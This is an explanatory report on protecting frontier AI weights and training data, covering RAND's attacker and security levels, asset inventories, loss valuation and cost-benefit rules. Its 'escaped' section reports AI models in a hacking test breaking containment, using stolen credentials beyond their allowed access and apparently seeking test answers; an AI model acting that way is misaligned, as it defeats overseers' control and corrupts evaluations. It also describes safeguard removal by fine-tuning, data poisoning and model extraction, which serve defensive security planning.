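# Judging the Security of Frontier AI Model Weights and Training Data

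## What model weights and training data are, and how they can be lost

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Training data is the material from which the model learned its weights. It consists of text and images from the web, licensed and personal data, examples that people write for the purpose, and practice tasks. Securing weights and training data means keeping them from people who should not have them and preventing anyone from secretly altering them. This is most urgent for frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Companies have always had a commercial reason to guard such models. The American research organisation RAND (2024) added that the risks from future models may become a matter of national security, so one company's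 weak security could harm people who never dealt with it.

### Weights and training data

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, in which many simple processing units pass signals to one another over connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Training runs examples through the network, measures the errors in its output and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions and the training time at weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

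This long first stage, pre-training, produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines it with smaller, more carefully chosen data, such as worked examples in a specialist field, people's ratings of the model's answers, and mathematics or programming tasks whose solutions a computer can check. A single model's training data therefore consists of several assets of different value. RAND points out that developers often scrape data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, in which case they never had exclusive control of it. A thief who takes scraped web text gains little that he could not have collected himself, but expert-written examples or personal records would be harder for him to collect. Whichever data he takes, he still has to pay to train a model on it.

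RAND singled out weights because someone who steals them doesn't have to train the model. Its 2024 report cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The weights already incorporate the results of the data, computing and researchers' improvements used in training. To run the model, the thief needs only computing power and the architecture, the plan of how the network fits together. RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

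### Access, possession and published weights

Most people who use a commercial model have access to it but do not possess its weights. They type requests into a website, or their software sends them through an application programming interface (API), and they receive answers. The weights stay on machines the developer controls, so the developer can record requests, filter answers and close accounts. Someone who possesses the weights has the file itself, and can run the model unobserved and change it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes that hostile users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, a further round of training that takes far less skill and computing power than building a model from scratch, and can then distribute the result.

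Access to a closed model can also enable harm. NTIA observes that users get around safeguards with cleverly worded requests or with the fine-tuning that some developers offer through their APIs. But a developer who notices can cut those users off.

A developer cannot delete or disable a copy of its model on someone else's disk, and the copy works as well as the original. A hosting site may take the file down, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on by other routes. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which the company Mistral AI deliberately published through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. The biggest models, however, are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so NTIA treats a model's size and use as relevant to whether takedown requests work. A criminal with a stolen frontier model may have to rent machines from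 a firm that must obey court orders, while a state with its own data centres can run the model there.

A model has open weights if anyone may download them, and closed weights if the developer lets people use the model but not download its weights. Open source is a broader term that usually also covers the code, training data and documentation, though people disagree about exactly what it requires. Some arrangements fall between open and closed weights. A developer may give the weights to vetted researchers but not the public, or let a customer run a closed model on the customer's own machines. In both cases someone outside the company has the weights, so keeping them secret also depends on that person's security.

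Once a developer has published a model, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of it. Anyone can get the same weights elsewhere, so securing the developer's copy no longer keeps them secret. Other protections still matter because users need to know that nobody has altered the copy they run, and the developer may still hold unpublished training data or a newer model. Whether to publish is a separate decision, which RAND thinks should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access.

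### Five events that reports confuse

News reports use "leak", "breach" and "theft" for at least five different events: theft of the weights, accidental exposure of files, unauthorised use through the normal interface, tampering, and imitation of a model from its outputs. Theft always gives someone else a copy of the weights, accidental exposure does so only if the exposed files include them, and the other three do not.

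Theft means that someone, whether an intruder or an employee, copies the weights without authorization. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak of a model that was then at the frontier, and arguably a second. It cited press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. This short list is weak evidence that theft is rare, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

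Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accidentally exposed internal material twice in March 2026. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company first left nearly 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Mythos. Days later, the company published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic blamed the code leak on human error in packaging a release and denied that it was a security breach. The leak exposed no weights, but it may have helped attackers, since an outside expert told Nolan that such code can reveal how a company's internal systems work.

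The "leak" of Anthropic's model Mythos reported in April 2026 was unauthorised use of the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online chat group reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate access to some of its systems, and the group guessed where the model was online. Anthropic said it was still investigating and had no evidence of access beyond a vendor's environment (TechRadar, *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*). Neither article describes anyone copying the weights, but both rest on the same Bloomberg report, so they count as one piece of evidence. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random chat group could get in, China already had. He was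 guessing about a different and much stronger attacker, and even if he is right about access, it would not follow that China has the weights.

The group's guess drew on an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Hackers had allegedly taken about four terabytes of data, including candidates' personal information. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the group's knowledge of Anthropic's file systems and naming habits to that breach. A theft from a training-data supplier helped outsiders reach a model, which is a good reason to assess data and weights together.

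"Escaped" is another misleading word. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, during an internal test of their hacking ability, had broken out of an isolated environment and into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and then used stolen credentials, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face had already warned that a breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. The incident was a data breach for Hugging Face and a containment failure for OpenAI, but ITPro does not mention any copy of OpenAI's weights leaving the company.

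Bengio and colleagues define tampering as secretly interfering with a system's development to influence its behaviour, for instance by inserting hidden code that gives someone unauthorised control. The form that most concerns training data is data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Tampering leaves the developer with every file, and the developer may go on to sell the altered model to millions of people. An intruder who could change the weights might also have copied them, so investigators who find evidence of tampering should also look for theft.

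Imitating a model from its outputs is usually called distillation. A developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on them. This can take little data. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art model. The student has its own weights and gains some of the teacher's abilities.

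Whether distillation counts as theft is a live political dispute. In July 2026, after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its model Kimi K3, two senior US officials described Chinese companies' distillation of American models as "stealing". Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* cautions that nobody outside knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own skill. RAND includes distillation among the attacks on weights because it covers theft, copying "or mimicry". It lists model extraction separately. In model extraction, an attacker tries to work back from a model's answers to its actual parameters. Success would give the attacker some or all of the weights, so it would count as theft.

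### Grades of attacker and levels of security

No protection stops every attacker, so judging security requires a scale of attackers. The usual one comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which drew on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It has five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each of which defines a corresponding security level, SL1 to SL5. The resources in the table are rough upper limits for a single operation.

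| Grade | Attacker | Level | What the level means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur: one person with limited professional skill, several days, $1,000, no existing tools or access | SL1 | Probably stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | A professional opportunist: one broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000, own tools, no existing access | SL2 | Probably stops most such efforts |
| OC3 | A crime syndicate: ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million, major attack infrastructure, no existing access. Or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | SL3 | Probably stops syndicates and insiders |
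| OC4 | A leading state-backed group on routine work: 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state powers such as intercepting communications | SL4 | Probably stops most such operations |
| OC5 | A top state's highest priority: 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, access built up over decades | SL5 | Could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

Researchers still use the scale as a common vocabulary. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses its lower levels to describe criminals who use AI, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) presents it as a way to distinguish adversaries. But the scale has some flaws that matter to anyone relying on a claimed level.

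*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that RAND describes its attackers in numbers but attaches no probability to "likely", and that one developer was vaguer still in promising security "generally aligned with" SL2. The missing probability matters because attackers try more than once. If a defence stops 95 per cent of operations of a given grade and faces 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

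Insiders are also hard to grade. A disgruntled researcher and a ten-person crime syndicate share a grade only because defending against each costs about the same, and only some of the measures that stop one also stop the other. SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

Each level also has a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures that experts thought a system would need. A system with all of these measures may still fail to stop the attacker. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and it offers the benchmarks as guidance, not as a compliance regime. The benchmarks cover only the secrecy of weights,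 so a company at SL4 could still train on poisoned data.

### The order of an assessment

The developer's security lead first lists the assets, since only the developer can know where every copy is, and an auditor checks the list for gaps. RAND says explicitly that its levels do not determine what outcome a model requires, so the board must choose the level of protection for each asset, within any limits set by law or a regulator. The security team should not make this choice alone, because a mistake could hurt many people outside the company.

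Once the security level is set, an auditor checks whether the controls exist and work. A control is a specific safeguard, such as requiring two people to approve before anyone copies weights. Independent testers then try to defeat the controls. The level must be chosen before this testing, because the board can learn little from a failed break-in until it knows how capable an attacker the testers were imitating. If a control fails, the board and the regulator judge how serious the lapse was and whether the repair holds. Finally, a regulator or a court assigns any blame, deciding whether the failure was bad luck, negligence or something worse.

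"Adequate" always means adequate for a named asset against a named attacker. A company might protect its newest model's weights adequately against an OC3 attacker while a contractor keeps the company's expert-written training examples in a database that an OC2 attacker could copy in full in a week.

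## Listing the assets and estimating what their loss would cost

A developer can protect only the copies it knows about, so its inventory needs a line for every copy of every asset. One line per model is not enough, because the developer has many versions of a model that the public knows by a single name. Each line records what the copy is, where it is, which people and programs can read it, who is responsible for it and when that person should delete it. The developer can then estimate what losing that copy would cost and whom the loss would hurt.

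### Building the inventory

Training software regularly saves checkpoints, snapshots of the weights from which a crashed run can restart. A checkpoint from near the end of training has almost all of the finished model's ability. The list should have a separate entry for the base model from pre-training, because it has not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Safety researchers may keep another version without safeguards to measure the worst a thief could do with it.

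Engineers also make compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely and cost less to run. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per weight but half a terabyte at four bits, so an alarm that goes off at one terabyte would miss the compressed copy. The number of fine-tuned copies grows with the number of customers and projects. Some consist only of a small file of changes, which is useless to a thief who lacks the underlying model.

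RAND names five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public API, and another organisation's machines. A security lead can ask the team responsible for each setting what it holds, then find copies the teams forgot to mention by checking storage bills, logs of training runs and large transfers, and contracts with customers and suppliers.

The asset list needs a separate line for each type of training data, from scraped text to practice tasks, and should include any copies that contractors hold. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) also count a model's outputs among the critical assets, because an adversary could use them to distil or reverse-engineer the model. They wrote this preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's top security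 level by 2028 or 2029.

Encryption keys belong on the list because anyone who has them can decrypt the weights. Experts told RAND that even in well-defended systems a few people, for instance in the legal department, may have "break glass" access to every relevant key for emergencies or compliance. RAND was particularly worried about this route because it bypasses many other defences and some of these departments are not technically skilled. The inventory should therefore name everyone who has access to the keys, including people who have never used it.

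An unlisted copy is often the weakest one because nobody maintains its defences, monitors it or removes departing employees' access to it. RAND treats gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls, none of which protect a forgotten copy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists likely hiding places, including personal devices, email attachments, old checkpoints and abandoned code repositories. It adds that extra copies of data contributed to breaches at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Uber and London's Heathrow Airport. The inventory itself should also be listed as an asset, because a complete one would show a thief where to look.

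### Four measures of value

The first estimate is replacement cost, which is how much a thief saves by stealing the asset instead of building an equivalent. The developer doesn't have to pay this amount, because it still has its own copy after a theft.

Published training costs can understate the cost of replacing a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compared this with analysts' estimates that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. That hardware also served other models, so the cost of replacing V3 lies between the two figures. The lower figure applies to a thief who already has the machines and know-how and would need only to repeat the final run. Anyone else would also have to pay for failed experiments.

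To estimate the cost of a lost lead, an assessor asks how many months a rival would need to match the asset without stealing it, and how much extra the developer would earn in that time by being ahead. Suppose a model brings in $50 million a month more than it would if a competitor sold an equal one, and three months of lead remain. A theft that wiped out the whole lead would cost the developer about $150 million. Sales are a poor guide to the value of a model that the company uses mainly in its own research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that as developers approach full automation of AI research, a frontier model's economic value comes increasingly from that internal work. Governments also care about the lead, but a lead over another state has no market price, so it is clearer to state it in months.

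Harm from misuse is the hardest of the four to estimate. The assessor should start from tests of the model without its safeguards, since a thief can remove them, and then ask what the same attacker could already do with the best model anyone can download. The difference is the harm the theft would add. In principle, one could multiply the number of likely attackers by the attacks each would make, the added chance of success and the damage per success, but nobody knows these numbers well. For a rare catastrophe, the plausible range may span several orders of magnitude, in which case a grade with a written scenario is more useful than a sum of money. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, names faster cyberattacks and novel pandemics as possible results of stolen weights. An assessor could start from these scenarios, but the article gives no probabilities for them.

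To estimate the harm to people whose data leaks, an assessor first counts them and sorts their records by type. The type matters because people can't change their medical history the way they can change a leaked password. Multiplying the number of people by a typical cost of fraud and lost time gives a rough total, but it leaves out the danger to a few of them, such as someone hiding from a violent former partner. The victims of a training-data theft may not be customers of any AI company. The breach at Mercor, for example, allegedly exposed job candidates' personal information. Models also memorise some passages of their training data, so stolen weights can expose people too.

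The developer bears most of the commercial loss. The public bears the harm from misuse, and the people in the data bear the harm from exposure, except for whatever a court or regulator makes the company pay. The inventory needs separate columns for the developer's loss and everyone else's. Otherwise, a company that counts only its own losses will neglect a model it has withdrawn from sale, which earns nothing but may still be able to help an attacker. The four estimates should not be added together, because what the thief saves and what the developer loses overlap, and a total would count the overlap twice.

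### How value falls as rivals catch up

A model's commercial value depends on what else people can get. If the best downloadable model is six months behind the best closed models on public sale, someone who steals one of those closed models gains about six months over someone who waits for a free download. The assessor should measure this gap separately for each ability that matters, since a downloadable model may be close behind in one and far behind in another. Stealing an unreleased model gives a thief a longer lead, because that model is also ahead of the closed models on sale.

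Replacement cost also falls as researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If a training run costs C today, matching it after t months costs about C × 2^(−t/8), assuming hardware prices stay the same. A $100 million run would cost $50 million to match after eight months and $12.5 million after two years. The data stop in 2023, so this is a rule of thumb for today's models.

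A stolen model's dangerous capabilities can outlast its commercial value. When a rival's closed model catches up, the developer loses its commercial lead, but criminals gain little because the rival can also filter requests and close accounts. Criminals get an equally capable model without those safeguards only if someone publishes one or another theft succeeds. The first stolen model is then as dangerous as before, but its theft adds less harm because criminals have an alternative.

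The danger declines when defenders catch up, which takes longer in some fields than in others. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks of learning about it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that biological threat detection and countermeasures take longer to scale up. A company can therefore lower a model's commercial grade as soon as competitors match the model, but it should lower the misuse grade only after testing what downloadable models and current defences can do.

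Personal records stay sensitive for as long as the people in them live. A stolen encryption key can also stay useful to a thief after it is replaced, because the new key protects new files but the old one still opens encrypted files the thief has already copied.

### Why know-how is harder to contain

Much of what makes a frontier model possible is knowledge that no single file contains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include new architectures, training methods, ways of cleaning data and ways to make a finished model cheaper to run. The term excludes weights and raw datasets. RAND published their study in July 2026 as a companion to its 2024 report on weights.

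Insights are hard to protect because their value has little to do with their size. A two-terabyte file takes time to copy, and a limit on outgoing traffic can stop the theft. Participants in the study's workshop pointed out that the idea behind the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Insights are also in code, chat messages, slides and people's memories, so the company cannot lock them in one server room. A researcher who moves to a competitor may not realise that something she knows is a secret.

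The study identifies 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Of these, 38 come from the earlier work on weights, and the other six matter because people can communicate an insight or see it on a screen:

- drawing it out of an employee in conversation
- learning it from a former employee
- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting microphones or cameras inside
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
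- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what it has learned

The experts consulted rated several of the 44 attacks as feasible even for OC1 amateurs, including those involving exposed passwords and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

Five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the five grades of attacker. The main tool is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how that data affects another team's secret training recipe. With no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. ISL1 secures the accounts and devices, but any employee can still open the recipe. At ISL2 the other team's leader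 sends her a summary of the part she needs. ISL3 gives each compartment a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement, and software logs what passes between compartments. At ISL4 each compartment has separate encryption keys, and two people must approve the transfer. At ISL5 the teams work in isolated buildings, Dr Chen does not know who is on the other team, and a security officer checks the summary before it reaches her on a physical storage device.

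Experts disagree about whether the upper levels are worth their cost. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. Only one of the study's twenty participants had AI research as an area of expertise, so the study is better evidence about how secrets leak than about how much these measures would slow research.

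The study also doesn't put a price on any insight. An insight's value depends heavily on who steals it. Anyone who can run stolen weights can use them at once, but a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. That person can, however, apply the recipe to every later model. An assessor also has to guess how soon someone else will discover the same insight or make it obsolete, which may take weeks or years.

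### Matching people to assets

A list of assets also shows which jobs are sensitive. The SL5 Task Force sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to their access to the models that need the highest protection and to critical infrastructure. These levels are separate from SL1 to SL5, which grade systems. Thiergart and colleagues want the company to assign a level to every job and review it each year, or sooner if the job's duties or access change significantly.

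SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access. Staff at every level complete a long background form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. Those at SenL-1 and SenL-2 also sign a standard confidentiality agreement and accept periodic criminal checks and account audits. SenL-3 adds a duty to report foreign contacts and places limits on second jobs. At SenL-4 the company also interviews the candidate and referees, and staff must give notice of travel. SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights, who accept intensive monitoring when they work on restricted systems and some restrictions after they leave. When two people must approve an operation on the weights, at least one must be a custodian. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times. The company repeats its screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and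 every 13 months at SenL-5.

This ties the burden on employees to the damage they could do. But a company cannot search government intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether it can vet people well enough against top state operations without government help. They also leave unresolved how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard and whether privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois permit the monitoring. The draft treats misaligned or compromised AI models as a form of insider threat too, but postpones the measures specific to them. In the meantime, the inventory can at least record which AI agents can read each asset, since a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase could show an employee secrets from a project he has no permission to open.

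### Six assets graded

Grading the impact of each loss lets a company compare different kinds of assets. ANSSI's *Sensitive Data and Processing* (2025), a guide from France's cybersecurity agency, recommends a single impact scale for the whole organisation and offers a model with four levels: minor (1), significant (2), serious (3) and critical (4). The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Data Security Levels* run from 0 to 5+ and also account for the likelihood of an adverse event. The French approach suits this stage better, because likelihood depends on attackers and defences that the company has not yet assessed.

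The table applies the French scale to an invented developer. The overall grade is the higher of the company's loss and the public's, because averaging them would understate a catastrophe for the public when the company's loss is small.

| Asset and location | Developer's loss | Others' loss | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights of an unreleased model, in the main data centre | 4 | 4 | 4 | Months ahead of rivals, and able to break into well-defended networks |
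| Late checkpoint of the current public model, on a research team's storage | 3 | 4 | 4 | Nearly as capable as the product, but has never learned to refuse requests |
| Compressed copy of a retired model, on a customer's machines | 1 | 2 | 2 | Tests show that downloadable models match it, even at dangerous tasks |
| Expert-written examples with the writers' identity documents, at a contractor | 2 | 3 | 3 | A rival could commission similar examples, but the writers would face years of possible fraud |
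| Key that decrypts the unreleased model's weights, in a key-management system | 4 | 4 | 4 | Takes the grade of what it opens |
| Training recipe, in shared documents and about thirty people's heads | 4 | 3 | 4 | Would save a well-equipped rival a year of experiments on every later model |

The checkpoint is the entry a company is most likely to grade too low, because the research team may see it as leftover working material. The retired model is graded 2 only because someone tested it against current downloadable models. Without that test, it should keep the grade it had when it was new. The key may be just 32 bytes long, but under the Task Force's scheme the people who control it would be SenL-5 custodians.

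## Deciding how much protection the assets need

A board that sees an asset graded 4 knows that losing it would be critical, but not whether preventing the loss is worth $10 million or $1 billion a year. Regulators and companies base precautions on how dangerous an asset is, how much of it someone holds, or whether the precaution prevents more harm than it costs. All three approaches apply the principle of proportionality, that precautions should grow with the risk.

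The methods for deciding how much protection an asset needs deal with different parts of one calculation. The expected loss from theft is the chance of a theft multiplied by the damage it would do. Testing a model for dangerous abilities helps an assessor estimate the damage. Counting grams of uranium or personal records does too, but the number of copies of a model mostly affects the chance of theft. Only a cost-benefit comparison includes the cost of the precaution, and it needs estimates of both the chance and the damage.

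### Scaling by dangerous capabilities

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, reports that several leading developers have promised to strengthen safeguards as their models become more capable. The developer tests each model for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and a result above a threshold triggers a higher level of protection. Each company sets its own thresholds. A company may also increase protection without proof that a model has such an ability, as Anthropic did in May 2025 because it could not rule out that its latest Claude model could help in developing biological weapons.

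This method focuses on harm to outsiders, so a dangerous model stays well protected even if it earns nothing. Its main weakness is that a developer can test a finished model only after the weights have spent weeks or months on the training machines. Upgrading security after the tests does not make a copy stolen earlier any less capable. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work on weights, suggests small secure facilities for models whose importance becomes clear only after training (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*), but these would protect a model only from the day it arrived. It is safer for a developer to choose the level of protection from a forecast before training starts and relax it later if the tests allow.

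Mitch and colleagues sketch a government scheme that would sort models by the computing used to train them. The developer knows that figure in advance and an inspector can check it. But a fixed amount of computing yields a more capable model every year, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a model trained just under a two-year-old threshold could match one that needed eight times as much computing when the threshold was set.

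### Scaling by quantity

Nuclear regulators have long tied security requirements to the weight of nuclear material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorts material by how useful it would be for making a secret nuclear explosive, and applies its strictest security rules to Category I. The main quantities in the NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* (special nuclear material) are below. Uranium-235 is the isotope that enrichment concentrates.

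| Category | Plutonium, or uranium-233 | Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20% or more | Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | Never |
| II | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | 10 kg or more |
| III | Over 15 g, up to 500 g | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |

To categorize a mixed stock, the operator adds the grams of highly enriched uranium-235 to 2.5 times the combined grams of uranium-233 and plutonium. A total of 5,000 or more puts the stock in Category I. A site with 3 kg of uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium scores 5,500, although neither amount would reach Category I alone. Under the Government of Canada's *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2006), an operator adds up each kind of material across a facility but counts stocks separately if they are at least a kilometre apart, so splitting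 a stock can lower its category.

The former US programme for chemical plants, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), used quantity only as a first filter. A site that held any of more than 300 listed chemicals above that chemical's threshold had to report it in an online survey. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, then assessed the site's risk. CISA released the sites it judged safe enough, placed the remaining sites in four high-risk tiers and required them to write security plans.

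CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, a 2019 fact sheet, lists two thresholds for some chemicals. Chlorine has a threshold of 500 pounds for theft and 2,500 pounds for a toxic release at the site, and nitric acid has thresholds of 400 and 15,000 pounds. A thief needs only enough for a weapon, whereas a release has to be large to hurt people outside the site. A threshold therefore makes sense only for a particular kind of attack.

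According to CISA's *Appendix A*, Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on July 28, 2023, after which CISA could no longer make plants report or carry out their plans. Mitch and colleagues cite a review which found that officials had not updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade.

The number of records is a reasonable first filter for personal data, because larger breaches usually hurt more people. The US health department publicly lists health-data breaches that affect more than 500 people. A regulator could use a similar threshold to decide which training datasets a developer must report, then judge the sensitivity of each one separately, since ten thousand psychiatric records may need better protection than ten million email addresses.

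### The Hand rule

The best-known legal test for comparing costs and benefits came from a shipping accident. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the barge's attendant had left the evening before. In the resulting case, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

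The rule follows from comparing two totals. Without the precaution, the expected loss is PL. With it, the owner pays B and still faces a smaller probability P′, so the total is B + P′L. The precaution is worth taking if

B + P′L < PL, or B < (P − P′)L.

Hand's version is the special case in which the precaution removes the risk completely, so P′ is zero. No security measure does that, so an assessor should use the longer version, which compares the cost with the *reduction* in expected loss.

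Precautions also affect one another's value. *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2005) gives the example of an accident that has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would cost $1,000, an expected loss of $100. The injurer can prevent it for $60, and the victim can halve the chance for $40. If neither acts, both are negligent, since the injurer could have prevented $100 of expected loss for $60 and the victim $50 for $40. But if the victim has already spent the $40, the injurer's $60 would prevent only the remaining $50 of expected loss, so a court that takes the victim's conduct as given would excuse the injurer.

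A court could instead judge each party as if the other had behaved efficiently. The cheapest solution here is for the injurer alone to spend $60, so he would be negligent if he didn't, whatever the victim did. Feldman and Kim think Hand took the other party's conduct as given, and they show that doing so can lead to inefficient results.

Suppose a developer neglects a cheap control, and the cloud company that hosts its weights partly makes up for it with an expensive one. A reviewer who takes the cloud company's spending as given may find that the developer did nothing wrong. The reviewer should compare what both companies did with the cheapest combination of controls that would have worked.

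### Whose losses count

Suppose that theft of a developer's weights would cost the developer $500 million and everyone else $20 billion. The developer can cut the annual chance of theft from 5 per cent to 1 per cent by spending $100 million a year.

| | The firm's losses only | Everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from one theft | $500 million | $20,500 million |
| Expected yearly loss at 5% | $25 million | $1,025 million |
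| Expected yearly loss at 1% | $5 million | $205 million |
| Reduction | $20 million | $820 million |
| Reduction minus the $100 million cost | −$80 million | +$720 million |

A firm that counts only its own losses will correctly calculate that the protection isn't worth buying. That calculation leaves out harm to others, which economists call an externality. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, which would not affect the company's peacetime profits. He adds that a firm may fall behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't. For both reasons, he and Mitch and colleagues doubt that market incentives are enough. Hand's rule covered harm to other vessels as well as to the owner's barge, so the right-hand column is the one that corresponds to a duty of care.

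An assessor should test each step of a security programme separately. Suppose the firm could then spend another $300 million a year to cut the chance from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. That step fails the test because it would save only $102.5 million, even counting everyone's losses. If a consultant presented both steps as one $400 million package, the combined saving of $922.5 million would hide the fact that the second step costs more than it saves.

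### The Gordon–Loeb ceiling

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) works out how much more a firm with some existing security should spend when it can choose any amount. The paper assumes that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum removes it. It also assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average costs, and faces no new fixed costs. Such a firm should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

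To get a number, one also has to assume how quickly the risk falls. In one of the two families of curves they studied, every dollar removes the same fraction of the risk that remains. Let E be the expected loss before any new spending, z the amount spent, and *a* the effectiveness of each dollar. The expected loss after spending z is E × e^(−az), where e is about 2.718, so the firm wants to minimise

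E × e^(−az) + z.

The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means that aE × e^(−az) = 1. Solving for the best amount gives z* = ln(aE) / a, and dividing by the expected loss gives

z* / E = ln(aE) / (aE).

The function ln(x)/x is greatest at x = e, where it equals 1/e, or about 0.37. The best amount to spend is therefore never more than about 37 per cent of the expected loss, however effective the security is. A small sum removes most of the risk if security works very well, but more spending is a waste if it works badly. If aE is below 1, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, so the firm should add nothing.

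In the other family, the expected loss falls to E/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how well security works and β is at least 1. The same steps give a maximum share of (β/(β + 1))^(β+1). This is 25 per cent when β is 1 and rises towards 37 per cent as β grows.

For the invented developer, the ceiling of 37 per cent of expected loss is $9.2 million if only the firm's losses count and $377 million if everyone's do. The $100 million precaution is far above the first ceiling and well below the second. Neither ceiling is a recommended budget. If each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk and $100 million removes four-fifths of it, the best amount to spend is about $174 million when everyone's losses count. A firm counting only its own losses would do best to spend nothing, because the first dollar would reduce its expected loss by only 40 cents.

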